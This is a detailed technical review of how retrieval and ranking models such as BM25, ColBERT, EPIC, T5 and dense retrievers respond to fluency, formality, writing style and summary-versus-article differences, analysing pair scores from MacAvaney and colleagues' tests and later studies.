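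The average also mixes sentences that lack a comma with sentences that are barely readable. Each sentence in JFLEG has a grammaticality rating from 1 to 4, averaged over six judges. A tester could use these ratings to compute separate pair scores for slightly and badly flawed sentences. If a model responds to fluency, its preference should grow as the learner's sentence gets worse. MacAvaney and colleagues do not report this breakdown.

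### Shuffled words, missing words and typos

MacAvaney and colleagues used JFLEG after running textual manipulation tests. In those tests, they shuffled words, inserted common misspellings, deleted punctuation and stop words (very common words such as "the" and "of"), and replaced each word with its dictionary form (lemmatisation).

The scores below are for passages from TREC Deep Learning 2019. A negative score means the model favoured the intact passage, so the sign is reversed from the fluency test.

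| Model | Words shuffled | Stop words and punctuation removed | Lemmatised | Typos added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ColBERT | −0.76 | −0.68 | −0.38 | −0.42 |
| EPIC | −0.76 | −0.78 | −0.25 | −0.50 |
| ANCE | −0.40 | −0.59 | −0.31 | −0.20 |
| T5, base size | −0.65 | −0.74 | −0.42 | −0.37 |
| VBERT | −0.38 | +0.18 | −0.04 | −0.09 |
| T5, large size | −0.76 | −0.80 | −0.44 | −0.27 |
| BM25 | 0.00* | 0.00* | 0.00 | −0.23 |
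| SBERT | −0.06 | −0.23 | +0.05 | +0.07* |

Shuffling text has a far larger effect than any correction of a learner's sentence. In the preprint, MacAvaney and colleagues suggest that fluency explains part of this effect, since shuffled text is not fluent. They note that the models most affected by shuffling also had the strongest preference for fluent sentences.

The 2022 scores partly support this. Shuffling doesn't change spelling, so the spell-checked column is the fairer comparison. Across the six neural models with relevance training, the size of the shuffling effect has a correlation of 0.88 with the spell-checked fluency score. With the learners' own spelling, the correlation is only 0.31, mostly because of the larger T5. MacAvaney and colleagues repeated the shuffling on ANTIQUE, a benchmark of 200 questions that call for explanations rather than single facts. With those results the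 correlation is 0.51, which can't be distinguished from chance with only six models.

However, shuffling also destroys meaning. A passage that explains which drug causes which side effect no longer does so once its words are in random order, and that alone is reason for a good ranking model to score it lower. In the preprint, shuffling scored −0.66 on relevant passages and −0.28 on the others for VBERT, and −0.85 and −0.67 for T5. A preference for fluency alone should affect both kinds of passage about equally. The larger effect on relevant passages suggests that shuffling also removed information the models had used to recognise relevance.

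A related test shuffles the sentences but leaves each one intact. The six models still favour the original, with scores between −0.10 and −0.20. Each sentence is as fluent as before, so this preference must come from something else, such as the flow of the argument or the position of the answer. In the preprint, however, shuffling words only within their own sentences gave scores nearly as low as full shuffling (−0.78 and −0.82 for EPIC), so most of the effect of full shuffling comes from word order inside the sentence.

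Shuffling only the prepositions is closer to a typical learner's mistake, choosing the wrong preposition. The larger T5 is the most sensitive of the six models to this change, at −0.31, although it had the weakest preference for fluent sentences in JFLEG with the original spelling. EPIC scores only −0.11, although its preference in JFLEG was among the strongest. If fluency were a single property that models detect to different degrees, the two tests should rank the models in about the same order.

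A further difficulty is that VBERT favours passages without stop words and punctuation, which are not fluent. The preprint shows that this preference comes from the non-relevant passages, where VBERT scores +0.34 for the damaged text, compared with −0.26 for relevant ones. The result varies widely between training runs of the same model, so it is weak evidence about BERT cross-encoders in general. It does show that a model can favour fluent sentences in JFLEG and still score a passage without stop words and punctuation above normal prose.

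These results make the preprint's suggestion plausible. Fluency may well contribute to the shuffling effect, but none of these tests measures how much, and the loss of meaning is probably the larger cause.

Typos can fall on the query words. If a passage about diabetes spells the word "diabetis", BM25 no longer counts it, and this happened often enough to give BM25 a score of −0.23. But in JFLEG, the query phrase is present and correctly matched in both sentences. This difference probably explains why EPIC is so sensitive to added typos (−0.50), while correcting the learners' spelling changes its fluency score by only 0.02. EPIC and ColBERT both match queries and documents by word fragments, which a misspelling breaks up.

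MacAvaney and colleagues found it surprising that typos generally hurt the neural models more than the lexical ones, since a language model should have learned common misspellings from its training text. They name ANCE on the TREC passages as the only exception, but their figures include a clearer one, VBERT, which scored −0.09. On ANTIQUE, all six neural models scored lower than BM25, with scores from −0.36 to −0.56 compared with its −0.32.

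### Grammar, wording and unfamiliar tokens

A corrected sentence in JFLEG usually differs from the original in several ways, so a single pair score isn't enough to identify which difference the model responded to.

Napoles and colleagues examined 100 of the pairs by hand. They found small repairs of one or two words, such as a tense, a plural or a spelling, in 69% of the corrections. Only 25% contained a larger rewording, and about 8% contained a larger rewording without any small repairs. The test therefore measures the absence of errors much more than natural phrasing, despite the dataset's purpose. The researchers also found that 23% of the corrections were still awkward.

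Other datasets would let a tester separate the kinds of error. In NUCLE, a collection of essays by students in Singapore, annotators labelled each correction with one of 27 error codes, and the Cambridge FCE corpus uses about 80. A tester could use these labels to build one test from wrong articles, another from wrong verb forms and a third from poor word choice. Correctors for both datasets could make only minimal edits, so the datasets would not cover natural phrasing.

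Unfamiliar tokens are harder to deal with. A neural model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or word fragments from a fixed list. A common word like "advertisement" may be a single token, but the model breaks a learner's "advertissment" into fragments it has rarely seen together. Its vectors for such a sentence may be poor, in which case the lower score would have nothing to do with grammar.

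*When Is Noise Response Universal?* (2026) shows that this depends on the model. Word-level damage to the text made 18 large language models and several sentence-embedding models worse along nearly the same curve. Changes to individual characters affected the models differently because each one split the altered words into tokens in its own way. A single misspelling changed the token sequence far more than a missing word did.

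Odd tokens cannot fully explain the ranking models' preference for fluent text. The preference remains after a spell checker removes most of the broken-up words. VBERT, EPIC and ColBERT also start from the same version of BERT and split text identically, yet their scores on the learners' sentences range from +0.10 to +0.24. That version of BERT converts everything to lower case, so these three models, unlike those that keep capitals, cannot react to a correction from "they" to "They".

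Even with correct spelling, a learner's sentence is less predictable than its correction, and models may respond to predictability itself. The learner's sentence may also be harder to understand. Someone searching for "world cup" would get more from a sentence about coaches and teamwork than from one that has "conches" and "term work" instead. In that case, a higher score for the correction would partly reflect its usefulness, and the JFLEG test does not control for this.

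### Later work on errors and non-standard English

Nobody appears to have rerun the JFLEG test on ranking models built on large language models. The evidence on newer models comes from experiments that change documents or queries in other ways.

The closest study is *Writing Style Matters* (2024), which tests dense retrievers built on BERT and on large language models. It used GPT-4o to rewrite Wikipedia passages in nine styles. Each passage answers a real Google question, and each retriever ranked the original and its nine rewrites by their similarity to that question. Among the five rewrites that were about as long as the original, most of the recent retrievers ranked the one with slang, abbreviations and emojis lowest.

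Models built on large language models varied widely in how strongly they preferred some styles over others. LLM2Vec-Llama-2 ranked all the styles about equally, while SFR-Embedding-2_R and gte-Qwen2 had the strongest preferences of all the models compared. A version of LLM2Vec with the same underlying language model as SFR-Embedding-2_R had much weaker preferences, which suggests that the later training matters more than the language model. However, a passage in slang can be fluent, so a preference for one style over another is not necessarily a preference for fluent text. The rewrites also replace many of the words in the passage, which makes them a weaker test of how models respond to errors than corrected sentences are.

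The style of the query also affects the ranking. When GPT-4o rewrote the questions in slang as well, most of the models switched to favouring the slang passages. These models had ranked slang low because it did not match the question, not because they had a fixed preference against it. Three models, including SFR-Embedding-2_R and gte-Qwen2, kept their original preferences. The JFLEG test cannot distinguish these two behaviours, because a noun phrase like "people" has no particular style. A tester could check by using a learner's question that contains errors as the query.

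Goel, Lee and Ramchandran (2025), in *SAGE*, tested five commercial embedding models, which work as dense retrievers, on 18 altered versions of each document in a set of standard benchmarks. They measured how much of the original ranking quality remained. The best model, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, kept 45.7%, while BM25, a lexical model, kept 24.0%. Each figure combines the effects of typos with those of inserted text, deleted passages and edits that altered the meaning, and a lower score for a document with a different meaning is often correct. The figures therefore don't measure sensitivity to spelling, and they don't contradict the earlier finding that lexical models cope better with typos.

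Errors in scanned documents are more natural test material. In *Revise* (2026), correcting the output of text-recognition software improved retrieval with an embedding model, and fixing spacing and how the text was divided helped substantially. Some models that corrected only one type of error made retrieval worse, apparently because they also changed correct text. However, scanning errors can make a word unrecognisable, and they include merged columns, which are rare in learners' writing.

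Non-standard spelling in documents is also a serious problem for lexical models, for the same reason as typos. *Cross-Dialect Information Retrieval* (2024) gives eight German dialect spellings of "München" (Munich), from "Minga" to "Minkcha", and BM25 treats each as a different word from the standard spelling. In *Resource-Lean Lexicon Induction for German Dialects* (2026), adding known dialect spellings to the queries improved BM25's results for all five dialects studied, although only about half of the queries contained a word with a known variant. A test like JFLEG would not detect this problem, because it discards any pair in which the two texts spell the query phrase differently.

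Work on retrievers built on large language models has concentrated on errors in the query. Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* that these models handle misspelt queries better than BERT-style retrievers do, and that larger Qwen3 models tend to be more robust. Replacing query words with synonyms still made most models perform worse. Dense retrievers encode queries and documents in much the same way, so some of the improvement on misspelt queries may carry over to misspelt documents. Li and colleagues did not test grammatical errors, so the models may still be sensitive to grammar.

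Dialect in queries still makes retrieval worse. *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries* (2026) compares health questions in African American Language with equivalent questions in mainstream English. All six retrievers ranked the right answer lower for the questions in African American Language. The gap was about 1.7 times as large for real patients' questions as for machine rewrites with the same content, but the two groups of patients also asked about different things. Even the smaller gap is probably an overestimate, since the rewriting introduced some noise.

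The documents in that experiment stayed the same, so the result does not show how the retrievers would score an answer written in African American Language. If they behave like most of the models in *Writing Style Matters*, such an answer might score well for a question in the same dialect and badly for one in mainstream English. Testing this would require pairs of answers with the same content in both dialects, preferably by human writers, and a query in each dialect for every pair.

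## Testing for a preference for formal text

The formality test takes its pairs from GYAFC (Grammarly's Yahoo Answers Formality Corpus), a dataset for training software to rewrite casual sentences formally. Rao and Tetreault (2018) describe the dataset in *Dear Sir or Madam, May I Introduce the GYAFC Dataset*. They took sentences from Yahoo Answers, a question-and-answer forum, and removed questions, sentences with web addresses, and sentences shorter than 5 or longer than 25 words. They then chose the two categories with the most informal sentences, Entertainment & Music and Family & Relationships, and paid crowd workers to write formal versions. For example, "Gotta see both sides of the story" became "You have to consider both sides of the story".

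Most of GYAFC has one rewrite per sentence, but the smaller parts for tuning and testing have four. MacAvaney and colleagues mention four annotators, so their pairs probably come from these parts.

In the formal-to-informal pairs, the formal sentences were themselves rewrites of forum sentences, so nothing in the dataset started out as formal writing. MacAvaney and colleagues don't report the two directions separately, although comparing them would help rule out an effect of editing.

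On a scale from −3 (very informal) to +3 (very formal), people rated the original entertainment sentences −1.23 on average and the formal rewrites +0.38. The test therefore compares casual prose with roughly neutral prose, so the result may not extend to legal or academic writing.

The query is the title of the original forum question. MacAvaney and colleagues discarded pairs without a traceable question or the required word overlap, which left 6,721. If they started from the test parts in both directions, which contain about 19,400 pairs, they lost roughly two thirds. The most misspelt and most thoroughly rewritten sentences are again likely to be missing. For example, GYAFC pairs "he iss wayyyy hottt" with "He is very attractive", and if the question had been "Is he hot?", neither version would have the required overlap with it.

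### Why formality might affect the score

In the preprint, MacAvaney and colleagues gave two reasons to expect a preference for formal text. Annotators may be more likely to select a formally written answer, and BERT was trained on books and Wikipedia, which are more formal than most text online. The 2022 article omits these reasons.

If the annotators are responsible for the preference, every model trained on MS MARCO should lean towards formal text. If pretraining is responsible, models that start from the same language model should have similar preferences.

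### The scores

These are the pair scores from the 2022 article. Positive scores favour the formal version, and asterisks again mark results that are not significant.

| Model | All pairs | Entertainment (2,960) | Family (3,761) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC | +0.16 | +0.19 | +0.13* |
| T5, large size | +0.15 | +0.23 | +0.08* |
| ANCE | +0.05* | +0.08 | +0.03* |
| T5, base size | +0.01* | +0.11* | −0.08 |
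| BM25 | −0.03 | +0.04 | −0.08 |
| WMD | −0.03* | +0.01* | −0.05* |
| VBERT | −0.05 | +0.04* | −0.12 |
| ColBERT | −0.07 | +0.01* | −0.14 |
| DocT5Query | −0.07 | −0.01 | −0.11 |
| LightGBM | −0.09 | −0.04 | −0.13 |
| SBERT | −0.15 | −0.11* | −0.18 |

Only EPIC and the larger T5 have a significant overall preference for formal text, so neither prediction holds. The scores of the six neural models trained on MS MARCO range from −0.07 to +0.16. VBERT, EPIC and ColBERT, which start from the same version of BERT, span that range.

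The annotators may still have had some influence. All six models score higher than SBERT, possibly because relevance training moved them towards formal text, although SBERT also starts from a different language model. The highest overall score in the preprint, +0.13, may also reflect relevance training, since it belongs to C-KNRM, which has no pretrained language model but did learn to rank from MS MARCO. However, KNRM had the same training, and its score of +0.03 is not significant.

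Valentini, Altszyler and Fajcik (2026) provide more direct evidence that models pick up annotators' habits. In *Do Neural Retrievers Prefer Certain Documents?*, they added a meaningless marker to 90% of the relevant documents in a training set and to 10% of the others, then fine-tuned two small dense retrievers on that set. The retrievers then had more trouble finding relevant documents without the marker. This didn't happen when the marker was equally common in both groups.

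Valentini and colleagues also studied three large retrievers already in use. On most of the datasets, a simple classifier could use a document's vector alone to predict, better than chance, whether annotators had marked it relevant to anything. Relevant documents that looked less like the marked ones were harder to retrieve. The marked documents tended to be comprehensive, self-contained summaries of mainstream topics, while annotators had often left fragmentary or highly technical text unmarked. Casual forum answers are often fragmentary, but highly technical text is usually formal, so this pattern of marking would not produce a simple preference for formality.

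### What the average conceals

VBERT has a clearer preference for informal text on family questions (−0.12) than its overall score of −0.05 suggests, and no significant preference on entertainment questions (+0.04). The smaller T5 looks indifferent overall, but it scores +0.11 on entertainment questions and −0.08 on family questions.

The overall score is an average weighted by the number of pairs in each category:

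s = 0.44 · s(entertainment) + 0.56 · s(family)

If there were three entertainment pairs for every family pair, VBERT's overall score would be 0.00 and BM25's would be slightly positive. The sign of the overall score can therefore depend on how many pairs of each kind pass the filters. Yahoo Answers has many other categories, such as business and travel, but there are no scores for them.

VBERT's drop of 0.16 between the categories is unlikely to be due to chance. The standard error of this difference would be at most 0.025 if the pairs were independent, and at most about 0.05 even if all four versions of a sentence always produced the same effect. ANCE's drop of 0.05 could easily be due to chance.

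All eleven models score lower on the family questions than on the entertainment questions. BM25 can't recognise formality, yet its score drops by 0.12, almost as much as VBERT's. The texts in the two categories must therefore differ in length or in the words they share with the questions, and this difference probably affects the other models too.

Rao and Tetreault found that the original family sentences were less informal than the entertainment ones. A smaller contrast in formality could weaken a preference for formal text but would not reverse it. Family questions often ask for personal advice, and casual answers may be more typical for such questions. MacAvaney and colleagues did not test this possibility.

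EPIC's result for family questions also changed between versions, from 0.00 in the preprint to +0.13 in the article, but it was not significant in either. Its preference on entertainment questions is better established, at +0.22 and +0.19 in the two versions.

### Why models with the same language model disagree

Some of the disagreement may come from chance in training. MacAvaney and colleagues trained VBERT and EPIC five times each, changing only the random seed, which affects, for example, the initial values of new parameters. Across all the dataset transfer tests, the typical standard deviation between runs was 0.095 for VBERT and 0.089 for EPIC.

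The two models' overall formality scores differ by 0.21. If the formality test varies as much between training runs as the typical test, the standard deviation of the difference is √(0.095² + 0.089²), or about 0.13. The gap is then only about 1.6 standard deviations, so two new training runs might produce a much smaller one. The formality test may be more stable, since the typical figure includes some very unstable tests, but its variation is unpublished.

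How a model compares the query and document may also matter. ColBERT matches each piece of the query to the most similar piece of the document, then adds up the similarity scores. An answer that repeats a question's casual wording scores higher on this measure, which could explain ColBERT's preference for informal text. This explanation is incomplete, though, because EPIC also matches individual vocabulary items but prefers formal text.

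Model size is another possible explanation. The two T5 models have the same design, pretraining and ranking data, but the larger one scores 0.14 higher. Without repeated training runs for T5, it is unclear how much of this difference is due to size.

### What else changes in a formal rewrite

Formal rewrites change about 29 characters per sentence on average, compared with 13 for the corrections in JFLEG. Rao and Tetreault examined a sample by hand and found that 47% of the rewrites contained a paraphrase, 46% a change of capitalisation and 40% a change of punctuation. Workers also deleted fillers such as "well" (26%), corrected spelling (14%) and expanded contractions (12%). VBERT, EPIC and ColBERT ignore capitals, so the changes of capitalisation can't affect them.

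People also rated the formal rewrites as more fluent, at 4.45 out of 5 compared with 3.90 for the originals. Since all six MS MARCO models favoured the fluent sentences in JFLEG, this difference should raise their formality scores. Yet ColBERT, which had the strongest preference for fluency when the learners' spelling was kept, favours the informal versions here. Either something else in these pairs outweighs fluency, or ColBERT's preference for corrected learner sentences doesn't extend to forum answers.

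If a model prefers informal text, shared words are the most likely reason. For example, one informal sentence in GYAFC contains "the tv series", and its formal rewrite contains "the television series". If the question contains "tv series", the informal version matches both words and the formal version matches only "series", so BM25 would score the informal version higher. The pair still passes the filter because "series" appears in both versions. The formal rewrites are also slightly longer on average (12.6 words instead of 11.9), which slightly lowers their BM25 scores.

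The vocabulary of a query can have a large effect on ranking. *The Vocabulary Gap Is an Equity Gap* (2026) tested three retrievers that rely on the words themselves, using paired formal and plain-language questions about public benefits. One of them ranked the right passage first for 84% of the formal questions but only 16% of the plain ones. The researchers wrote the pairs, so these figures don't estimate how often real users have this problem.

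Dense retrievers can fail in a similar way. *Where Does Retrieval Fail?* (2026) tested dense retrieval on questions about farming. The right document was among the top ten results for 97% of safety questions, which used the same chemical codes and variety names as the documents, but for 9% of farmers' everyday questions. Farmers described symptoms such as yellowing leaves, while the documents named the virus. The two sets of questions may also have differed in difficulty.

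Rewriting can also change the meaning. "I've watched it and it is AWESOME!!!!" became "I viewed it and I believe it is a quality program", which is much less enthusiastic. People rated the rewrites 4.57 on a six-point scale for preserving meaning, between "roughly equivalent" and "mostly equivalent".

A tester could check for the effects of shared words and length by keeping only pairs whose two versions have the same length and contain the same question words. If VBERT's −0.12 on family questions then disappeared, shared words or length would probably be the cause. GYAFC's training set has more than 100,000 pairs, so enough should remain.

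### Ten versions of one passage

*Writing Style Matters* covers a wider range of styles, with nine rewrites of each Wikipedia passage. The questions and passages come from the Natural Questions dataset.

| Style | Instruction to GPT-4o | Length compared with the original |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Rewrite, with no style specified | similar |
| 1 | Formal, concise and factual | similar |
| 2 | Clear and simple | similar |
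| 3 | Informal, with emojis, abbreviations and slang | similar |
| 4 | Polite and somewhat formal | similar |
| 5 | Formal, detailed and technical | longer |
| 6 | Energetic and motivational | longer |
| 7 | Friendly and casual, with anecdotes | longer |
| 8 | Emotive, with metaphors and stories | longer |

Each model ranks the ten versions from 1 (most similar to the question) to 10. A style's average rank over all the questions shows how much the model favours it. If style had no effect, every average would be about 5.5.

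The paper then summarises the ten average ranks in an unfairness score:

unfairness = (highest average rank − lowest average rank) × standard deviation of the average ranks

A model with no preference scores 0. The maximum score is about 25.8, for a model that always puts the ten versions in the same order. Their average ranks would then be 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10, which gives 9 × 2.87.

The formula multiplies two measures of spread, so doubling the distance of every average rank from 5.5 quadruples the score. For ordinary questions, gte-Qwen2's score (19.29) is about 14 times that of LLM2Vec-Llama-2 (1.35), but its average ranks are only about four times as spread out. The score also doesn't show which styles a model favours, and because there is no threshold, a tiny but consistent difference in similarity can produce a large score.

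BM25, like LLM2Vec-Llama-2, ranks all ten versions about equally. SFR-Embedding-2_R and multilingual-e5 favour the clear and simple version most, followed by the Wikipedia original. They are also the only models compared that were trained partly on text generated by language models. This may explain their preference, but the paper doesn't test it by retraining them. gte-Qwen2 almost always ranks the original first.

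Across the models, the slang, energetic, friendly and emotive versions usually do worst, and the original and the clear, simple version do best. Three of the nine instructions ask for some degree of formality, but none of the resulting versions is among the overall favourites. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) therefore overstates the result when it cites the paper as evidence that dense retrievers favour "specific writing styles such as formal text".

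Length also complicates the comparison. The energetic, friendly and emotive versions are all longer than the original and share fewer words with it, so their low ranks may have little to do with tone. The slang version is about as long as the original, so its low rank is better evidence that style affects ranking, but it also replaces more words than the other versions of that length.

### When the question changes style

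The slang questions came from a larger experiment in which GPT-4o rewrote the questions in all nine styles and the models ranked the same ten passages again. These are the unfairness scores for three kinds of question, with the average over all ten kinds. The averages are recalculated from the individual scores because several averages in *Writing Style Matters* don't match those scores.

| Model | Original question | Slang question | Emotive question | Average of ten |
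|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 1.10 | 0.53 | 9.30 | 2.86 |
| LLM2Vec-Llama-2 | 1.35 | 3.46 | 11.79 | 3.70 |
| all-mpnet-base | 3.30 | 2.71 | 7.32 | 2.91 |
| bge-large | 5.75 | 6.39 | 6.16 | 4.26 |
| mxbai-embed-large | 6.01 | 4.79 | 5.50 | 4.62 |
| all-roberta-large | 7.37 | 3.20 | 1.14 | 3.56 |
| gte-large | 9.25 | 7.95 | 2.16 | 7.45 |
| multilingual-e5 | 11.29 | 8.44 | 4.05 | 10.23 |
| SFR-Embedding-2_R | 16.14 | 16.34 | 7.21 | 14.66 |
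| gte-Qwen2 | 19.29 | 16.28 | 16.04 | 18.12 |

All but three models switch to the slang passages when the question is in slang. multilingual-e5 and SFR-Embedding-2_R still favour the clear and simple version, and gte-Qwen2 still favours the original.

Similar scores can therefore reflect different preferences. The favourite style of bge-large changes when the questions are in slang, although its score only moves from 5.75 to 6.39. A low score may also combine two opposing tendencies. With ordinary questions, all-roberta-large favours the Wikipedia original, but its score falls from 7.37 to 1.14 when the questions are emotive, perhaps because their match with emotive passages offsets its usual preference.

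Matching does not require a model to represent style. BM25's score rises from 1.10 to 9.30 when the questions are rewritten to be emotive, even though the passages stay the same, so the rewritten questions must share more words with some versions than with others. Dense retrievers probably respond to these shared words too.

To separate a fixed preference from matching, a tester needs both versions of the question as well as both versions of the document. Let D(q) be the model's preference for the formal document when the question is q:

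D(q) = R(q, formal document) − R(q, informal document)

fixed preference = ½ · [D(formal question) + D(informal question)]

style matching = ½ · [D(formal question) − D(informal question)]

Suppose D is +0.6 for the formal question and −0.2 for the informal one. The fixed preference for formal text is +0.2, and the effect of matching is 0.4. A tester who used only the informal question would conclude that the model favours informal text. This calculation assumes that both questions have the same meaning, and its matching effect includes any effect of shared words.

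The style of a question also affects whether a retriever finds the answer. Cao, Bhandari and colleagues (2025), in *Out of Style*, had GPT-4o mini make questions less formal and left the documents unchanged. On MS MARCO, the retriever Contriever then found the answer in its top five results for 40% fewer questions, and ModernBERT Embed, a newer model, did so for 16% fewer. Contriever was trained without relevance labels, so annotators' preferences can't explain its sensitivity to style.

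However, the informal questions were about 14 tokens longer on average. "Who is the author of Dolores Claiborne?" became "Hey, do you happen to know who wrote Dolores Claiborne? I'm kinda curious!" Cao and colleagues argue that length is not the cause, because questions translated into Afrikaans and back became slightly shorter and still gave worse results. That result shows length isn't the only cause, but the extra words may still have contributed. Making the questions more polite added about 7 tokens and reduced Contriever's results on MS MARCO by 16%.

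### How the two designs compare

| | Formality test with GYAFC | *Writing Style Matters* |
|---|---|---|
| Texts | single sentences from forum answers | Wikipedia passages |
| Rewriter | crowd workers | GPT-4o |
| Style of the source texts | informal | encyclopaedic |
| Query | title of the forum question | Google question and nine rewrites of it |
| Measure | pair score with a threshold | average rank without a threshold |
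| Models | lexical models, dense retrievers and cross-encoders, 2019 to 2021 | BM25 and nine dense retrievers, most of them newer |

In both designs, models differ in their preferences, even when they share an underlying language model. VBERT's preferences differ from EPIC's, although both models start from BERT, and SFR-Embedding-2_R's differ from those of the LLM2Vec model with the same base. BM25's preferences are small in both designs for the original questions.

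Most of the dense retrievers in *Writing Style Matters* rank informal text low, but VBERT, ColBERT and SBERT slightly favour it in GYAFC. This could be because models prefer text that matches the style of the question, since forum questions are often casual and Google questions are usually plain. The sources of the informal text also differ. People on a forum wrote most of the informal text in GYAFC, while GPT-4o produced the slang passages by rewriting encyclopaedia text to imitate internet style.

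A preference for unedited text would produce the same pattern. The unedited text is always informal in GYAFC and always encyclopaedic in *Writing Style Matters*, so a model that favoured it would appear to favour informal writing in the first design and disfavour it in the second. Such a preference could explain why gte-Qwen2 consistently prefers the Wikipedia original, or the model may have been trained on those passages. Either explanation would differ from source bias, which favours the machine-written version.

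A tester could check this with pairs where neither text is a rewrite, such as a formal and an informal answer that two people wrote independently to the same question. The answers would differ in content as well as style, so annotators would first have to select pairs whose two answers are equally relevant.

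## Testing for a preference for summaries over full articles

The pairs in the summary test come from XSum and CNN/Daily Mail, two collections of news articles for training software that summarises text. The query is the article's title, and a positive pair score means the model favours the summary over the article's body. MacAvaney and colleagues present the result as a preference for succinct text, assuming that a summary is more succinct than its article. The two texts also differ in other ways, some of which depend on how each dataset obtained its summaries.

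### Where the summaries come from

Narayan, Cohen and Lapata (2018), in *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!*, built XSum from 226,711 BBC articles from 2010 to 2017. Each article opens with a sentence that gives its main point, usually written by the article's journalist. Narayan, Cohen and Lapata (2019), in *What is this Article about?*, explain that this sentence is often in bold. The BBC's web pages give it its own HTML label, so a program can extract it as the summary. *To Point or Not to Point* (2021), a study of summarising software, confirms that only the rest of the article serves as the source document.

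The "full article" in XSum therefore lacks its opening sentence. One article begins "Authorities said the incident took place on Sao Joao beach", without explaining what the incident was. The missing sentence reported that a light aircraft had killed a man and a child in an emergency landing on a beach in Portugal. The words "Portugal", "aircraft" and "killed" do not appear in the remaining text.

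CNN/Daily Mail does not have this problem. For *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend* (2015), Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues collected articles and their accompanying bullet points from both publishers. The bullet points reword the article instead of copying its sentences, and the article is complete without them. MacAvaney and colleagues used the version from See, Liu and Manning's *Get To The Point* (2017), whose summaries average just under four sentences.

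Most of the figures below come from Narayan and colleagues. The overlap row compares the summary with the first one to four sentences of the article using ROUGE-1, which scores shared words on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | XSum | CNN | Daily Mail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words per article | 431 | 761 | 653 |
| Words per summary | 23 | 46 | 55 |
| Summary words that are not in the article | 36% | 17% | 17% |
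| Overlap between summary and start of article | 16 | 29 | 41 |
| Test pairs in the 2022 article | 17,938 | 7,154 | 18,930 |

MacAvaney and colleagues kept a 10% sample because the datasets are large. If they sampled from all the articles, about 79% of the sampled XSum pairs, 77% of the CNN pairs and 86% of the Daily Mail pairs were in the test. The rule that both texts must share a word with the title probably removed most of the others.

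This rule favors the summaries. An article of several hundred words will nearly always contain a title word, so most of the discarded pairs must be ones whose summary contains none. BM25 gives such a summary a score of zero. If BM25 clearly preferred the article in every discarded pair, including those pairs would lower its pair score from +0.66 to +0.31 on XSum and from +0.37 to +0.06 on CNN.

### The scores

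These are the pair scores from the 2022 article. Asterisks mark results that are not significant.

| Model | XSum | CNN | Daily Mail |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMD | +0.91* | +0.74* | +0.54 |
| BM25 | +0.66 | +0.37 | −0.01* |
| DocT5Query | +0.66 | +0.41 | +0.06 |
| SBERT | +0.58 | +0.02* | −0.37 |
| VBERT | +0.49 | +0.16 | −0.26 |
| ANCE | +0.47 | −0.28 | −0.56 |
| ColBERT | +0.33 | −0.33 | −0.71 |
| EPIC | +0.18 | −0.72 | −0.93 |
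| LightGBM | +0.18 | −0.43 | −0.80 |
| T5, large size | +0.07 | −0.54 | −0.58 |
| T5, base size | −0.09 | −0.58 | −0.63 |

Ten of the eleven models favour the summary in XSum, while all seven neural models favour the full article in Daily Mail. Every model has its highest score on XSum and its lowest on Daily Mail. For ColBERT, ANCE and EPIC, the two scores differ by more than 1, which is over half the length of the scale. ANCE's preference depends on the dataset, so it makes little sense to say that it prefers summaries or full articles in general.

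SBERT, the control without relevance training, has a stronger preference for XSum summaries than any of the six neural models trained on MS MARCO, so it is unlikely that relevance training causes that preference. Of those six, only VBERT favours the CNN summaries, and its score on that dataset varies widely between training runs.

### Why BM25 favours BBC summaries

A short calculation can show how BM25's preference arises. Suppose the article about the accident was titled "Plane lands on Portugal beach" (an invented title). BM25 software usually ignores "on" and reduces words to their stems, so "landing" and "landed" both match "lands". For simplicity, assume that every word has an IDF of 1, and that k₁ = 1.2, b = 0.75 and avgdl = 73 words, the average for MS MARCO passages.

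The part of the formula that depends on length is

K = k₁ · (1 − b + b · |d| / avgdl)

The length term in the denominator equals 0.56 for the 21-word summary and 3.68 for the 274-word article. The summary contains "beach" once, which adds 1 × 2.2 / (1 + 0.56) = 1.41 to its score. The article contains "beach" four times, which adds only 4 × 2.2 / (4 + 3.68) = 1.15.

The table shows how many times each title word occurs and, in brackets, how much those occurrences add to the score. The last column is for the BBC article with its opening sentence restored to its original position.

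| Title word | Summary | Article in XSum | Article with its opening sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| plane | 0 (0) | 9 (1.56) | 9 (1.53) |
| lands | 1 (1.41) | 3 (0.99) | 4 (1.11) |
| Portugal | 1 (1.41) | 0 (0) | 1 (0.45) |
| beach | 1 (1.41) | 4 (1.15) | 5 (1.23) |
| Total | 4.23 | 3.70 | 4.32 |

In XSum, the summary scores higher than the article even though the summary doesn't contain "plane". Restoring the article's opening sentence raises its score slightly above the summary's. A different title could change the outcome, but the effect is probably common, because journalists usually name the place and the event in the opening sentence.

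Length alone can't explain why BM25's preference disappears in Daily Mail. For an article to gain as much from a title word as a summary that uses it once, it has to use the word at least K(article) / K(summary) times. With average lengths, this is about 10 times in XSum, 11 in CNN and 9 in Daily Mail. If only length mattered, BM25 would favour the summaries about equally in all three. (MacAvaney and colleagues don't report which avgdl they used. A larger value would lower all three numbers, but they would remain close together.)

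The difference must therefore come mostly from the title words. MacAvaney and colleagues suggest that BBC summaries repeat many words from the title while the long articles may not. They do not mention that XSum removes the opening sentence from each article, which is one reason the articles would lack those words.

### How EPIC's preference reversed

In the 2020 preprint, EPIC favoured the summaries in all three datasets, but in the 2022 article it had the strongest preference of any model for the full text in CNN and Daily Mail. The results for BM25 and VBERT changed little or not at all.

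| Model | XSum 2020 | XSum 2022 | CNN 2020 | CNN 2022 | Daily Mail 2020 | Daily Mail 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | +0.66 | +0.66 | +0.37 | +0.37 | −0.02* | −0.01* |
| VBERT | +0.49 | +0.49 | +0.16 | +0.16 | −0.15 | −0.26 |
| EPIC | +0.38 | +0.18 | +0.45 | −0.72 | +0.52 | −0.93 |

A score of +0.52 means EPIC clearly preferred the full article in at most 24% of the Daily Mail pairs. A score of −0.93 means it clearly preferred the full article in at least 93% of them.

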